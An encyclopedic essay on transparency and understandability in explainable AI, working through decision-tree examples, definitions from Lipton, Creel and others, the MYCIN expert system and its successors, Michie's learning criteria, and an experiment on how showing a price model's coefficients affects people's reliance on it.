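# Understandability and Transparency in Explainable AI

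## What transparency and understandability mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make automated systems clear to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Its roots go back to the expert systems of the 1970s, but most of the literature is recent. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counted publications by year and found that interest spread through the research community only from 2017.

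Transparency is the degree to which people can inspect a system or the process around it. Understandability is the degree to which a given group of people can grasp how a system works or why it produced an output. A system can have either property without the other. A company can publish every line of a program that nobody can follow, and a bank can tell a customer clearly and correctly why it refused a loan while keeping the program behind the refusal secret. Many papers still use the two words interchangeably, since people often come to understand a system by inspecting it.

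Most such systems are built around a model, a procedure that turns inputs (say, facts about a loan applicant) into an output (a prediction of whether the applicant will repay). Programmers write some models by hand. Others come from machine learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how inputs become outputs, until the predictions fit past cases well. A simple credit model may have a dozen parameters, while a large neural network, made of layers of small calculating units joined by weighted connections, can have hundreds of billions. A model's internals are its code, rules, parameters and intermediate calculations.

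A black box is a system whose internals are hidden or too complex to follow. Mittelstadt defines the term similarly in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Publishing a system's internals removes the secrecy but not the complexity. In 2016, Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Owners may keep their code secret, the people affected may lack the training to read it, or the mathematics of machine learning, which handles many variables at once, may be a poor match for human reasoning. In the third case, the developers have trouble understanding the system too.

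### Two decision trees

A decision tree is one of the easiest kinds of model to draw. It starts with a yes-or-no test, called the root. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. In a complete binary tree of depth *d*, every path from the root to a leaf has *d* tests, and the tree has 2^*d* leaves and 2^*d* − 1 tests in total.

Suppose a bank uses a decision tree of depth 3 to decide on loans. The tree has 8 leaves and 7 tests, which cover income, late payments and existing debts. A loan officer could quickly memorize it and then predict its output for any applicant. The officer could also notice patterns in the model as a whole, for instance that late payments make no difference for applicants with a high income.

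If the bank replaces its tree of depth 3 with one of depth 12, the new tree has 4,096 leaves and 4,095 tests. Written as one rule per leaf, at fifty rules to the page, it fills 82 pages, and each rule has 12 conditions. The new tree has 512 times as many leaves, but a single prediction takes only four times as many tests, 12 instead of 3. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that a tree can be much larger than the length of a route through it, and suggested that being able to work through a model by hand might therefore mean two things, working through the whole model or working through a single prediction.

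With the 82-page printout, the officer can still tell an applicant in a minute or two why the bank turned her down. It is harder to find out whether the model ever refuses somebody for earning *more*, because that requires comparing leaves scattered across the whole printout. Researchers call an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the whole model global. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, warns against substituting one for the other. A program might have only one path that anyone can trace, the one that fails at once and prints an error message. Nobody would call the program transparent because of that path, since the judgment would then depend on "the luck of the simplest path".

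Even a route of twelve tests through a decision tree can be hard to follow. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, cite the old finding that people can hold about seven items, give or take two, in working memory. A long route can often be shortened because several of its tests concern the same feature. For example, three tests on income can be combined into one range, and twelve tests on four features into four ranges. However, someone has to combine them, because the printout lists each test separately.

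A reader can also understand one region of a large tree, which is more than a single output but less than the whole. Once the answers to the first nine tests on a route are fixed, the remaining tree has depth 3 and is no bigger than the one on the index card. Sokol and Vogt note more generally that a reader can ignore most of a large tree when only one region of it matters. An officer who handles only young applicants with no debts may need just one such region. However, the large tree contains 512 of these small trees, and someone who has understood a handful of them has learned little about the rest.

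People can also misunderstand a small decision tree, even when they can see all of it. According to Sokol and Vogt, Bell and colleagues reported in 2022 that people asked to pick the most important feature from a drawing of a decision tree tend to pick the one at the root. Sokol and Flach (2021) write in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that people without technical training make this mistake. The root feature may not be the most important, although the guess is sensible because the usual training methods put at the root whichever test best separates the training cases on its own. For example, a loan-approval tree might have only three tests. The root asks whether the applicant lives in a city. City applicants get the loan if they earn more than 30,000 a year, and country applicants if they earn more than 28,000. Where the applicant lives changes the outcome only for people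 who earn between 28,000 and 30,000. Income alone settles every other case, so a reader who picked the root feature as the most important would be wrong.

### Lipton's kinds of transparency, and Creel's

Definitions of transparency usually start from Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", which distinguishes three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if, for example, mathematicians can prove that it will always reach one unique solution. They can prove this for linear models (which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results) but not for modern neural networks.

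The large tree is decomposable, because "debts above 9,000?" is a plain question wherever it occurs. The tree is simulatable for one applicant at a time, but hardly at all as a whole. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, and that a deep enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability also has limits, because the "intuitive meaning" of a weight can depend on what else the modeller included. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age or a weak immune system.

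Lipton's concept of transparency partly covers understandability, because it requires that a person can work through the model and make sense of it, not just have access to it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of simple model types, still sorts its candidates by Lipton's three kinds of transparency and limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable. However, it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the route from input to output is fully open to scrutiny, whereas Lipton applied the term to the training procedure.

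Creel, a philosopher of science, asks what a skilled user of a scientific program needs to know, and sets aside secrecy and untrained readers. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the program carries out, meaning its high-level logic. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of the three without the others.

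Suppose the bank's tree was trained on data that followed a rule close to "refuse when debts exceed a third of income". A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate that ratio, through many separate tests on debts and on income. Somebody could read all 4,095 tests and know exactly how the model is put together, yet miss the one-line rule behind them. Neither the rule nor the tests would reveal that a clerk had entered one applicant's monthly salary where the form asked for the yearly figure. Finding that error requires examining the particular run. Creel's own examples include cosmic rays that flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes. Another is a score that predicts reoffending, which may draw on arrest records. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same offence, reading the code will not expose the skew in those records.

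### Rival definitions

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers sometimes use "transparency" for a property of AI systems and sometimes for what the people who face those systems are in a position to know. Much of the disagreement over definitions follows this distinction.

In their survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define transparency in terms of understandability, calling a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. What counts as understandable depends on the audience, the people the system is meant to be clear to. They call audience the cornerstone of the field and also include it in their definition of explainability, by which an explainable model supplies details or reasons that let a particular audience follow how it works without difficulty.

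On this definition, the index-card tree is transparent to a loan officer. The large tree, posted in full on the bank's website, mostly is not, though it could count as transparent to a lesser degree because each test makes sense on its own. This matches one ordinary use of the word. But the definition barely distinguishes a bank that posts its large tree from one that hides it, so a regulator who wants publication can't ask for it by asking for transparency.

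A definition from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, goes further in the same direction. A model is transparent to a person if and only if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree. Understanding here requires more than a feeling of clarity. An applicant understands why the bank refused her if she accepts an explanation that tells her what depends on what and can use it, for example to work out what would have happened at a higher income. This is a good test, and the definition also covers Burrell's three sources of opacity, since secrecy, lack of training and complexity all leave somebody unable to understand. But under this definition the same published tree is transparent to the analyst who built it and opaque to the applicant, and it could become transparent to her if she took a class, even if the bank changed nothing.

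In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) distinguish properties of the system from the user's knowledge. They argue that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues don't resolve the ambiguity between the two, because their survey describes interpretability first as a passive trait of a model and later as an ability to explain. Verhagen and colleagues treat transparency and explainability as properties of the system, which is transparent when it discloses its elements and explainable when it clarifies how they relate. Interpretability and understandability describe what the user knows as a result. For example, a rescue robot discloses information when it says "We should search the kitchen", and clarifies it by adding "because my sensors show two trapped people".

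This works for the bank, up to a point. Posting the 4,095 tests is transparency, a note on why the bank looks at debts would be explainability, and the bank can find out whether applicants understand either by asking them. But Verhagen and colleagues also say that transparency makes an incomprehensible system interpretable, and that explainability then makes it understandable. An 82-page printout is clearly disclosure, yet most applicants would find the system as incomprehensible as before. Verhagen and colleagues do say that disclosure works best when it fits what the user already knows, and their own examples are single sentences about a robot's next move, where this problem hardly arises.

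*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) calls a system opaque if the user cannot see how inputs lead to outputs, and interpretable if the user can see, study and understand its mathematics. A comprehensible system accompanies its output with symbols, mostly words or pictures, that let the user connect the output to the input. Such a system can still be opaque, so the three categories are not successive levels. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls this combination a "communicating black box". Doran and colleagues compare such a system to a doctor who tells a patient what the tests showed without explaining how the tests work, but who would go through the technical reasoning with a colleague.

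If the bank keeps its large tree secret but prints two lines on each refusal letter, one about the applicant's debts and one about late payments, the system is both comprehensible and opaque by this account. The published tree is harder to classify. Doran and colleagues list decision trees among the interpretable models without mentioning size, but their definition requires the user to understand the mapping from input to output. Whether a user can understand that mapping in a tree with 4,096 leaves depends very much on the user. Doran and colleagues are also wary of the letter, because the reader has to supply the reasoning that connects the symbols, and two readers with different backgrounds may form different explanations from the same two lines.

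Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, think transparency doesn't need a separate category, at least for practical purposes. They divide explainability into interpretability, which means that an explanation is clear and compact, and fidelity, which is how accurately it describes the model. They argue that fidelity already covers transparency, because hidden internals limit how accurate an explanation can be.

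This seems too hasty, because the bank has the tree even if nobody else does, and can generate two accurate lines from it. The letter is then as faithful (accurate about what drove the output) as it would be if the tree were public. But the applicant, a journalist or a competitor cannot check it. A careless or dishonest bank could print two lines that had nothing to do with the decision, and the letter would look the same. Measuring accuracy does not capture this harm from secrecy, which is a reason to keep a separate word for openness.

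Sokol and Vogt put their position in the subtitle of their paper: transparency is necessary but insufficient for comprehensibility. They take over a formula from the earlier work of Sokol and Flach:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Context)

The vertical bar means "given", and the context includes both the setting and what the audience already knows. Nobody could calculate with this equation, but it puts the parts in a useful order. Sokol and Flach give the example of an object falling off a table. Everyone can see it fall, but how well they understand what happened depends on how much physics they know.

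When the bank's tree grows from depth 3 to depth 12, it stays just as transparent, but readers can no longer reason through it. Sokol and Flach suggest having an algorithm do the reasoning. It starts at the applicant's leaf and checks the neighbouring leaf under the same final test. If that leaf has the opposite prediction, a single test separates refusal from approval, and the bank can write that it would have granted the loan if her debts had been below 9,000 and everything else unchanged. This statement is true of the model because it comes directly from the tree, but it covers only one applicant, and the nearest leaf may not give the easiest change for her to make. Paying off a debt may be far harder than a change that leads to a more distant leaf.

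The word "necessary" conflicts less than it first appears to with the account of Doran and colleagues, whose comprehensible systems can be opaque. Sokol and Flach speak of transparent *insights* into systems that may themselves be black boxes, so only the information that reaches the person has to be open. An applicant could find the 9,000 threshold from outside by resubmitting the same form with smaller and smaller debts. This would produce a true statement about how the model behaves without revealing its internals. Sokol and Vogt accept such statements as truthful, if partial.

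They also describe the opposite case, in which a linear model has very few inputs and is very easy to inspect, but its inputs are features that another program constructed and that have no meaning in ordinary terms. The reader can see all the weights, but reasoning will hardly help them understand the model.

Mittelstadt reserves "transparency" for how people designed, tested and governed the system, and treats questions about how a model functions as questions of interpretability. Transparency in this sense covers the system's surroundings, meaning the data, people, organisations, rules and markets among which an algorithm operates, so a bank could score well on it with either tree.

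### The case for models that people can read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for using small models instead of large ones. She argues that where the stakes are high, as in medicine or criminal justice, people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of relying on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a model has been trained. Such a method commonly builds a second, simpler model that imitates the first, but there is no guarantee that the two always match. If they did, the first model would be unnecessary. Rudin also disputes the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate, arguing that for many tasks a simple model predicts about as well as a complicated one.

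Sokol and Flach quote Rudin's definition of an "interpretable" model as one that satisfies constraints drawn from knowledge of its field. For a loan model, one such constraint is that a higher income, with all else equal, must never turn approval into refusal. This constraint is appealing because it applies to the whole model. No loan officer could confirm it from the 82-page printout, but a program could by comparing the leaves in pairs. There are about 8.4 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The officer would then know something important about all 4,096 leaves without reading them.

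Sokol and Vogt accept the engineering but object that Rudin's definition assumes an audience of engineers and experts in the field. A model that satisfies these experts may mean nothing to a patient or a borrower. Rudin acknowledges that a transparent model can grow too large to understand, and suggests showing people only the relevant part. But choosing that part is itself a way of explaining the model after training, so the two camps are not clearly separate. Many developers also believe that complicated models have a real accuracy advantage in tasks such as recognising images and translating text, where the inputs are thousands of pixels or words and there is no prospect of a model that fits on an index card.

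Some critics object that an unfaithful explanation explains nothing. Defenders of post-hoc methods reply that science relies on models known to be inaccurate. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, yet students who learn it still come to understand why things fall. This shows that some inaccuracy is compatible with understanding, but not how much is acceptable for a given person. Newton's errors matter little to a physics student, but a borrower deciding whether to appeal may lose a great deal if the explanation is wrong in her case. She cannot tell whether it is from an average accuracy of 95 per cent.

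### Whether understandability can be measured

In *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, Rozario and Čevora (2023) propose that we stop pursuing explanations for ordinary users. At the consultancy Arca Blanca, where they work, they have watched clients come to prefer a simplified explanation to the more accurate model it was supposed to explain. They argue that transparency is objectively measurable, while interpretability and explainability are not. Whether an explanation succeeds depends on the listener. They report that "quantum physics" explains the double-slit experiment to one of them but not to the other. They argue that trust should instead come from transparency and rigorous testing. Patients, for example, take medicines whose workings nobody fully knows, because trials have shown that they help.

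Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede part of this. They write that it is hard to judge objectively whether someone has understood something, but that one could address objectively how far a model's internals can be explained.

Understanding is hard to measure, but schools do it all the time, imperfectly, by asking questions. Sokol and Flach propose to do the same with explanations. One established method is forward simulation, in which a person predicts what a model will output. For example, a researcher could give a hundred applicants the bank's tree and ten new cases, then count the correct answers. Researchers have run such experiments with models that predict prices. The count will differ between a hundred applicants and a hundred loan officers, as it should, because understandability depends on the audience.

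A high score may not show that someone understands the model. Anyone who can read can follow twelve yes-or-no tests to the right leaf, so nearly everybody with the printout should score full marks on the large tree. Sokol and Flach warn that a person can replicate a process without understanding it. They cite the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers notes in Chinese by following a rule book. A better exam would have people work without the printout, say what would have to change for a refused applicant to succeed, or say whether the model treats city and country applicants alike. People who scored ten out of ten with the printout might do no better than chance on the last question.

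Transparency is also harder to measure than Rozario and Čevora suggest. It is easy to check whether a bank has published its code, parameters and training data. But if one bank publishes its decision tree without the data, and another publishes its data without the tree, there is no common unit for comparing their transparency. The check also wouldn't distinguish a printout that labels the features only as x1 to x40 from one that names them. To rank such cases, somebody has to decide what the openness is for. Rozario and Čevora rate a system as low in transparency if its training data is unavailable, because outsiders then can't validate the system for themselves. That is a sound reason, and it starts from what those outsiders need to be able to do.

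## Expert systems whose rules could be read: MYCIN and after

An expert system gives advice by applying if-then rules that its builders collected from human experts. In a short history of the field, Héder gives the common view that the makers of such systems could keep them under intellectual oversight, or at least knew that they could inspect them and see exactly what was going on. The makers of MYCIN, the best-known of these systems, could inspect it in this way, but it is more doubtful that they had intellectual oversight of it, as a member of the team discovered when he tried to teach medical students from its rules.

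Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on the likely cause of an infection and which drugs to give. Its medical content consisted of several hundred rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a short example: if the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it is Neisseria. The .8 is a certainty factor, which is how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true. The programmers composed all the rules from only 60 building blocks and gave each block an English template, so the program could print any rule as a readable sentence.

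### Chains of rules, and two commands for reading them

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. If the goal was to identify an organism, the program collected every rule that drew a conclusion about identity and tried them one by one, checking each rule's conditions in order. If a condition depended on something not yet determined, such as the organism's broad category, determining it became a new goal with its own rules, whose conditions could set further goals. When no rule could help, the program prompted the physician for the information. It also stored all the goals, rules and answers in a branching record.

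In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. The program prints the rule it is applying and lists the conditions already established (the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) separately from the one still open. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives evidence of .8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY moves one level up the chain of rules and shows that another rule uses this category to determine the organism's identity.

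The HOW command moves down the chain of reasoning. When the physician asks how the program established the point about oxygen, it cites rule 27 and the certainty factors the rule contributed. When she asks about the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

MYCIN was unusually open, even by current standards. Its explanations were the rules themselves, translated into English, so they were faithful by construction.

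### Teaching from the rules

William Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON on top of MYCIN. The plan seemed safe because MYCIN had done well in formal evaluations and already had explanation commands. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982; journal version 1983), Clancey reports his surprise at how little those commands could do for a student.

Part of the trouble was that MYCIN answered WHY by showing which rule needed the information and what that rule would conclude. A student who types WHY may instead want to know why the rule is true, or why the question comes up now and not later, but MYCIN did not contain the knowledge needed to explain either.

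Clancey's clearest example is a rule about an antibiotic: if the patient is under 8, don't prescribe tetracycline. He had joined the project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay on why this one rule was so hard to understand. As Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he knew all the words and still couldn't see why the rule was correct. The argument behind it has five steps:

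1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug settles in the child's growing bones, through a process that Clancey calls chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth discolour.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

The rule contains the first step and the last. The three in between appeared nowhere in MYCIN, so no command could print them.

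A student who has memorized the rule would do perfectly on forward simulation, because the rule is enough to predict that the program will withhold tetracycline from a six-year-old. But suppose the child has an infection that may kill her, and tetracycline is the drug that would work. A physician who knows that the rule is meant to protect her teeth will deliberately break it to try to save her life. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether the drug would stain her teeth or kill her. Nor can they tell whether the age limit should be 8 or 7, the number given in Clancey's 1993 essay. A reader who knew the reason for the rule could look up when permanent teeth finish forming.

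The program did not need the missing steps to reach a decision, because they are the same for every patient. The experts did not consciously go through them either. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, many could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. Disclosing more of MYCIN's internals would therefore not have helped, since nobody had concealed the steps.

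Adding the steps raises the problem of where to stop, because each one rests on finer ones. Clancey notes that the tetracycline argument soon arrives at chemical bonding. His solution is that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already accept, such as that people don't want black teeth. By this standard, whether an explanation is good depends on its audience, and some false explanations qualify. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by telling themselves that bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have discredited that account, but it is easy to understand and leads students to the right diagnosis.

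The certainty factors in the rules were also harder to interpret than they looked. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the paper, points out that each one combines the strength of the evidence for a diagnosis with the importance of considering that diagnosis when choosing treatment. A physician who sees .4 beside an organism therefore cannot tell how much of the number reflects the chance that the organism is present and how much reflects the danger of missing it.

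### The order of the conditions

MYCIN's rule about alcoholism shows a different gap. It has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria.

The order of the conditions in a MYCIN rule controlled what the program did next, although in logic the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference. The first three conditions took the consultation from the general to the specific, so that the program determined whether the patient had meningitis before it considered what kind. The condition about age prevented the program from asking about a child's drinking. Only the condition about alcoholism was evidence for the two bacteria, but the rule shown on the screen did not distinguish between these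 roles.

The rules themselves were also ordered, but not for a medical reason. MYCIN tried them by number, and the numbers reflected when someone had entered each rule. If a student noticed that the program asked about one thing before another, the order might have reflected a physician's strategy or just when the rules were entered.

Clancey concluded that people need three other kinds of knowledge to learn from a rule, which he calls support, strategy and structure. Support is the set of reasons why the rule is true. Strategy is the plan that determines which goals and questions come first. Structure is the set of classifications that connects a general plan to the relevant rules, such as a list of the common and unusual causes of a disease. MYCIN had very little structure, and it contained no statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

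The gaps mattered for performance as well as for teaching. Clancey describes patients in the San Francisco Bay Area with a fungal meningitis normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had not been there; freak winds had carried the organism to them. An expert can make sense of such cases by knowing how the infection spreads, which a program that has only the usual associations does not know.

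### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt the system and moved its strategy into separate rules called metarules. These determine what the program does next and contain no medical terms. One metarule is to pursue any unusual causes. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the organisms labeled "unusual causes" and investigates each in turn. By 1983 the system had 74 metarules for 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis.

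Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, show the effect on answers to WHY. A physician who types WHY when the program asks about the severity of a headache is told that it is trying to characterize the data it has just obtained, and that severity is a characterizing feature of headache. If she types ABSTRACT, she gets the general principle with no mention of headache. The system also adapted its vocabulary to the user, telling a computer scientist that a finding "triggers" a hypothesis and a physician that the two are strongly associated.

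These answers explain why a question comes up now, but they would not help with the tetracycline rule. Clancey compared several expert systems, including NEOMYCIN, and found that none stored the support for its rules. The metarules also lacked justifications, which Hasling and colleagues list as future work. They also report from trials that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. This makes such explanations hard to follow for novices, who most need to learn the strategy.

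Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, addressed the justifications. He compared an expert system to a cook who follows a recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for. His test case was the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one.

In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure or why it was reducing the dose. Others were unsure what the program's questions meant. One wondered whether kidney function could count as "stable" if it was abnormal but steady.

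The old program could describe its method because it could translate its code into English. When a user asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, the answer was that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Its description of a thyroid check also included every item it added to or removed from its internal lists. Swartout thought these details were more likely to confuse than to enlighten a physician. They were accurate, and leaving them out would have made the program less transparent but easier to understand.

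In XPLAIN, Swartout instead wrote down medical facts and general principles of treatment, and had a second program assemble the advisor from them. According to the facts, low potassium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, and together they can cause ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The principle was that if a finding adds to a danger that the drug also causes, the advisor should check for the finding and lower the dose if it is present. The second program searched the facts for such findings, found low potassium and high calcium, wrote a check for each, and recorded the match.

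When a physician later asked why the advisor needed the potassium level, it printed the causal path from potassium to fibrillation and the resulting reduction in dose. If she then asked about calcium, it printed a shorter answer that included the parallel with potassium.

This is close to what the tetracycline rule lacked. The reason shown to the user is the one used to build the program, so the justification is faithful to how the advisor was made, though it is only as good as the facts entered. The method does not cover questions about the meaning of words. A larger limitation is that it requires a program built by reasoning from recorded facts. When a training algorithm fits a model to past cases, there is no such reasoning to record.

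By 1993 Clancey doubted that any representation could be transparent on its own. He wrote that a "glass box" is a relation between a design and the practices of a community. If he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to defeat it with cases from the clinic and to explain why it failed. This would require far more understanding than predicting the program's output.

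### Michie's criteria

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, made the effect on people part of how to judge machine learning. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarize his three criteria:

- **Weak:** the system predicts better as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
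- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than she would after studying the training data alone.

Without the comparison in the ultra-strong criterion, a machine could be credited with what people would have worked out from the examples anyway. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, gives a looser version that requires only that the system can teach its hypothesis to a human. It places AlphaGo, the program that defeated top human players of the board game Go, in the weak category along with most modern machine learning.

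Michie's strong learning is close to transparency, and his ultra-strong learning to understandability. His scale doesn't strictly apply to MYCIN, which learned nothing because experts supplied its rules. But those rules had the symbolic form that strong learning requires, and they still made poor teaching material. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) values the ultra-strong criterion because it makes explanation testable, since researchers can check whether people correctly use what the machine has learned.

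### Testing people on learned programs

Nobody ran that check for thirty years. Muggleton and colleagues worked in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which a system uses examples and background facts to produce a short program of logical rules. They modelled their test on the reading comprehension exercises that schools give to children. In a sample item, X is p of Y if X is p1 of some Z and Z is p1 of Y, and X is p1 of Y if X is Y's father or mother. The reader is told that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, and is asked whether John is p of Harry.

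He is, because p means grandparent and p1 means parent. A reader who notices this can answer any further question about the family without consulting the program again.

Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S, P), as the average accuracy with which people from S, after studying P briefly, can use it to classify new cases without seeing it again. Because they no longer have the program, they can't classify the cases by merely tracing its steps on paper. The definition also makes comprehensibility depend on who is reading the program, since it is measured for a specific population.

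In their first experiment, people studied programs with and without invented predicates, which are helper concepts like p1 that a learning system defines for itself. How well people understood a program depended on its complexity and on whether it contained symbols without meaningful names. Naming a symbol "parent" instead of p1 affects how well people understand the program, but not the answers a computer gets or how much of the program people can inspect.

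The second experiment applied the ultra-strong criterion to a learning system called Metagol. Participants could not learn a relational concept from the examples, but they could correctly apply the definition Metagol had learned when they were given it. Muggleton and colleagues infer that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once somebody states them in the abstract.

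The result meets Michie's criterion, but participants learned to use a definition. Clancey had observed that for some of MYCIN's rules, such as those that follow from a definition, saying so is enough explanation, while causal rules need much more. Someone who can apply the definition of a grandparent understands it fully. But students given the tetracycline rule would also score almost perfectly on this test with no idea why the rule holds.

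### The cognitive window

A readable program can also do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) moved the test to simple two-person games and compared people who learned with the help of a machine-learned program with people who learned alone. Some programs led to significantly better play than unaided learning, but others led to significantly worse play, even though they too were symbolic and readable.

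The proposed reason is a "cognitive window" with two limits, which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates as conjectures. According to one, an explanation is harmful if the hypothesis space, the set of candidate programs that a learner might have to search, is too large for working memory. With *m* rule templates, at most *j* conditions in each and *p* predicate names to fill the slots, there are at most *m* × *p*^(*j*+1) possible rules, because the conclusion needs a name too. Two templates, two conditions and five names give 250 candidates for a single rule and more than 15 million for a program of three rules.

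The other limit is that an explanation brings no benefit if running through the program in one's head is no easier than a solution that relies on less extra knowledge. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who can see that she has two in a row gains nothing from a procedure that finds the same winning square by counting pairs across the board.

The window suggests that publishing a model in readable form can do harm. It is less helpful as a design rule, because applying it requires estimates of users' working memory and of the effort of the solution they would otherwise have used, and both vary between audiences.

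These experiments used compact logic programs, and a natural next step is to have a language model explain such programs in ordinary prose. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations from language models could teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which example to ask about next. The explanations were not yet sufficient. Language models have improved considerably since then, but a newer model would still have to meet Michie's criterion, which fluent prose alone does not satisfy.

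## Showing people a price model's workings

In the game experiments, some readable programs left people playing worse than if they had learned alone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar harm from a formula that needs only multiplication and addition. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, and preregistered them by recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

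The participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, and the researchers varied only how they presented the model to each group. Any difference between the groups must come from the presentation or from chance.

### The design

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York. Participants saw eight facts about each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. They also saw the price predicted by a linear model, whose weights are called coefficients.

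Half of the participants with a model had one that used only bathrooms and square footage, and the other half had one that used all eight features. Within each half, some people saw the coefficients and others saw a closed box labelled "model". A fifth group worked without a model. To keep the two models alike, the researchers gave them the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage. They also chose apartments for which the two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, agreed in all but one case.

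For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 participants, about 250 per group, through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning their actual prices, before moving on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves.

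These answers yield three measures. The gap between a participant's guess of the model's prediction and the actual prediction measures how well they can simulate the model. The gap between the prediction and the participant's own estimate measures how closely they follow it. Following the model closely was a good idea on ten ordinary apartments, because it was more accurate than the participants. The third measure is the same gap between prediction and estimate on the last two apartments, which were unusual and which the model priced far too high. A large gap on these meant that the participant had corrected the model's mistake.

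### One bedroom, three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explained the two-feature model to participants in plain English. It comes to this:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms add $700,000 even though they leave less room for everything else. In ordinary apartments, a second bathroom tends to come with more bedrooms, which is probably part of why the coefficient is so large. But a linear model adds the same amount for each bathroom in every apartment.

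The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no actual selling price. Their claim that $1.5 million is far too much relies on common sense, with some support from the real apartment they showed just before it. That apartment had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the formula gives a price of $1,190,000.

People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw the closed box. Those with two visible coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average, so they barely corrected the model's error. The researchers had understandably expected that seeing "$350,000 per bathroom" on the screen would make the error easier to catch, although their recorded hypothesis said only that the groups would differ.

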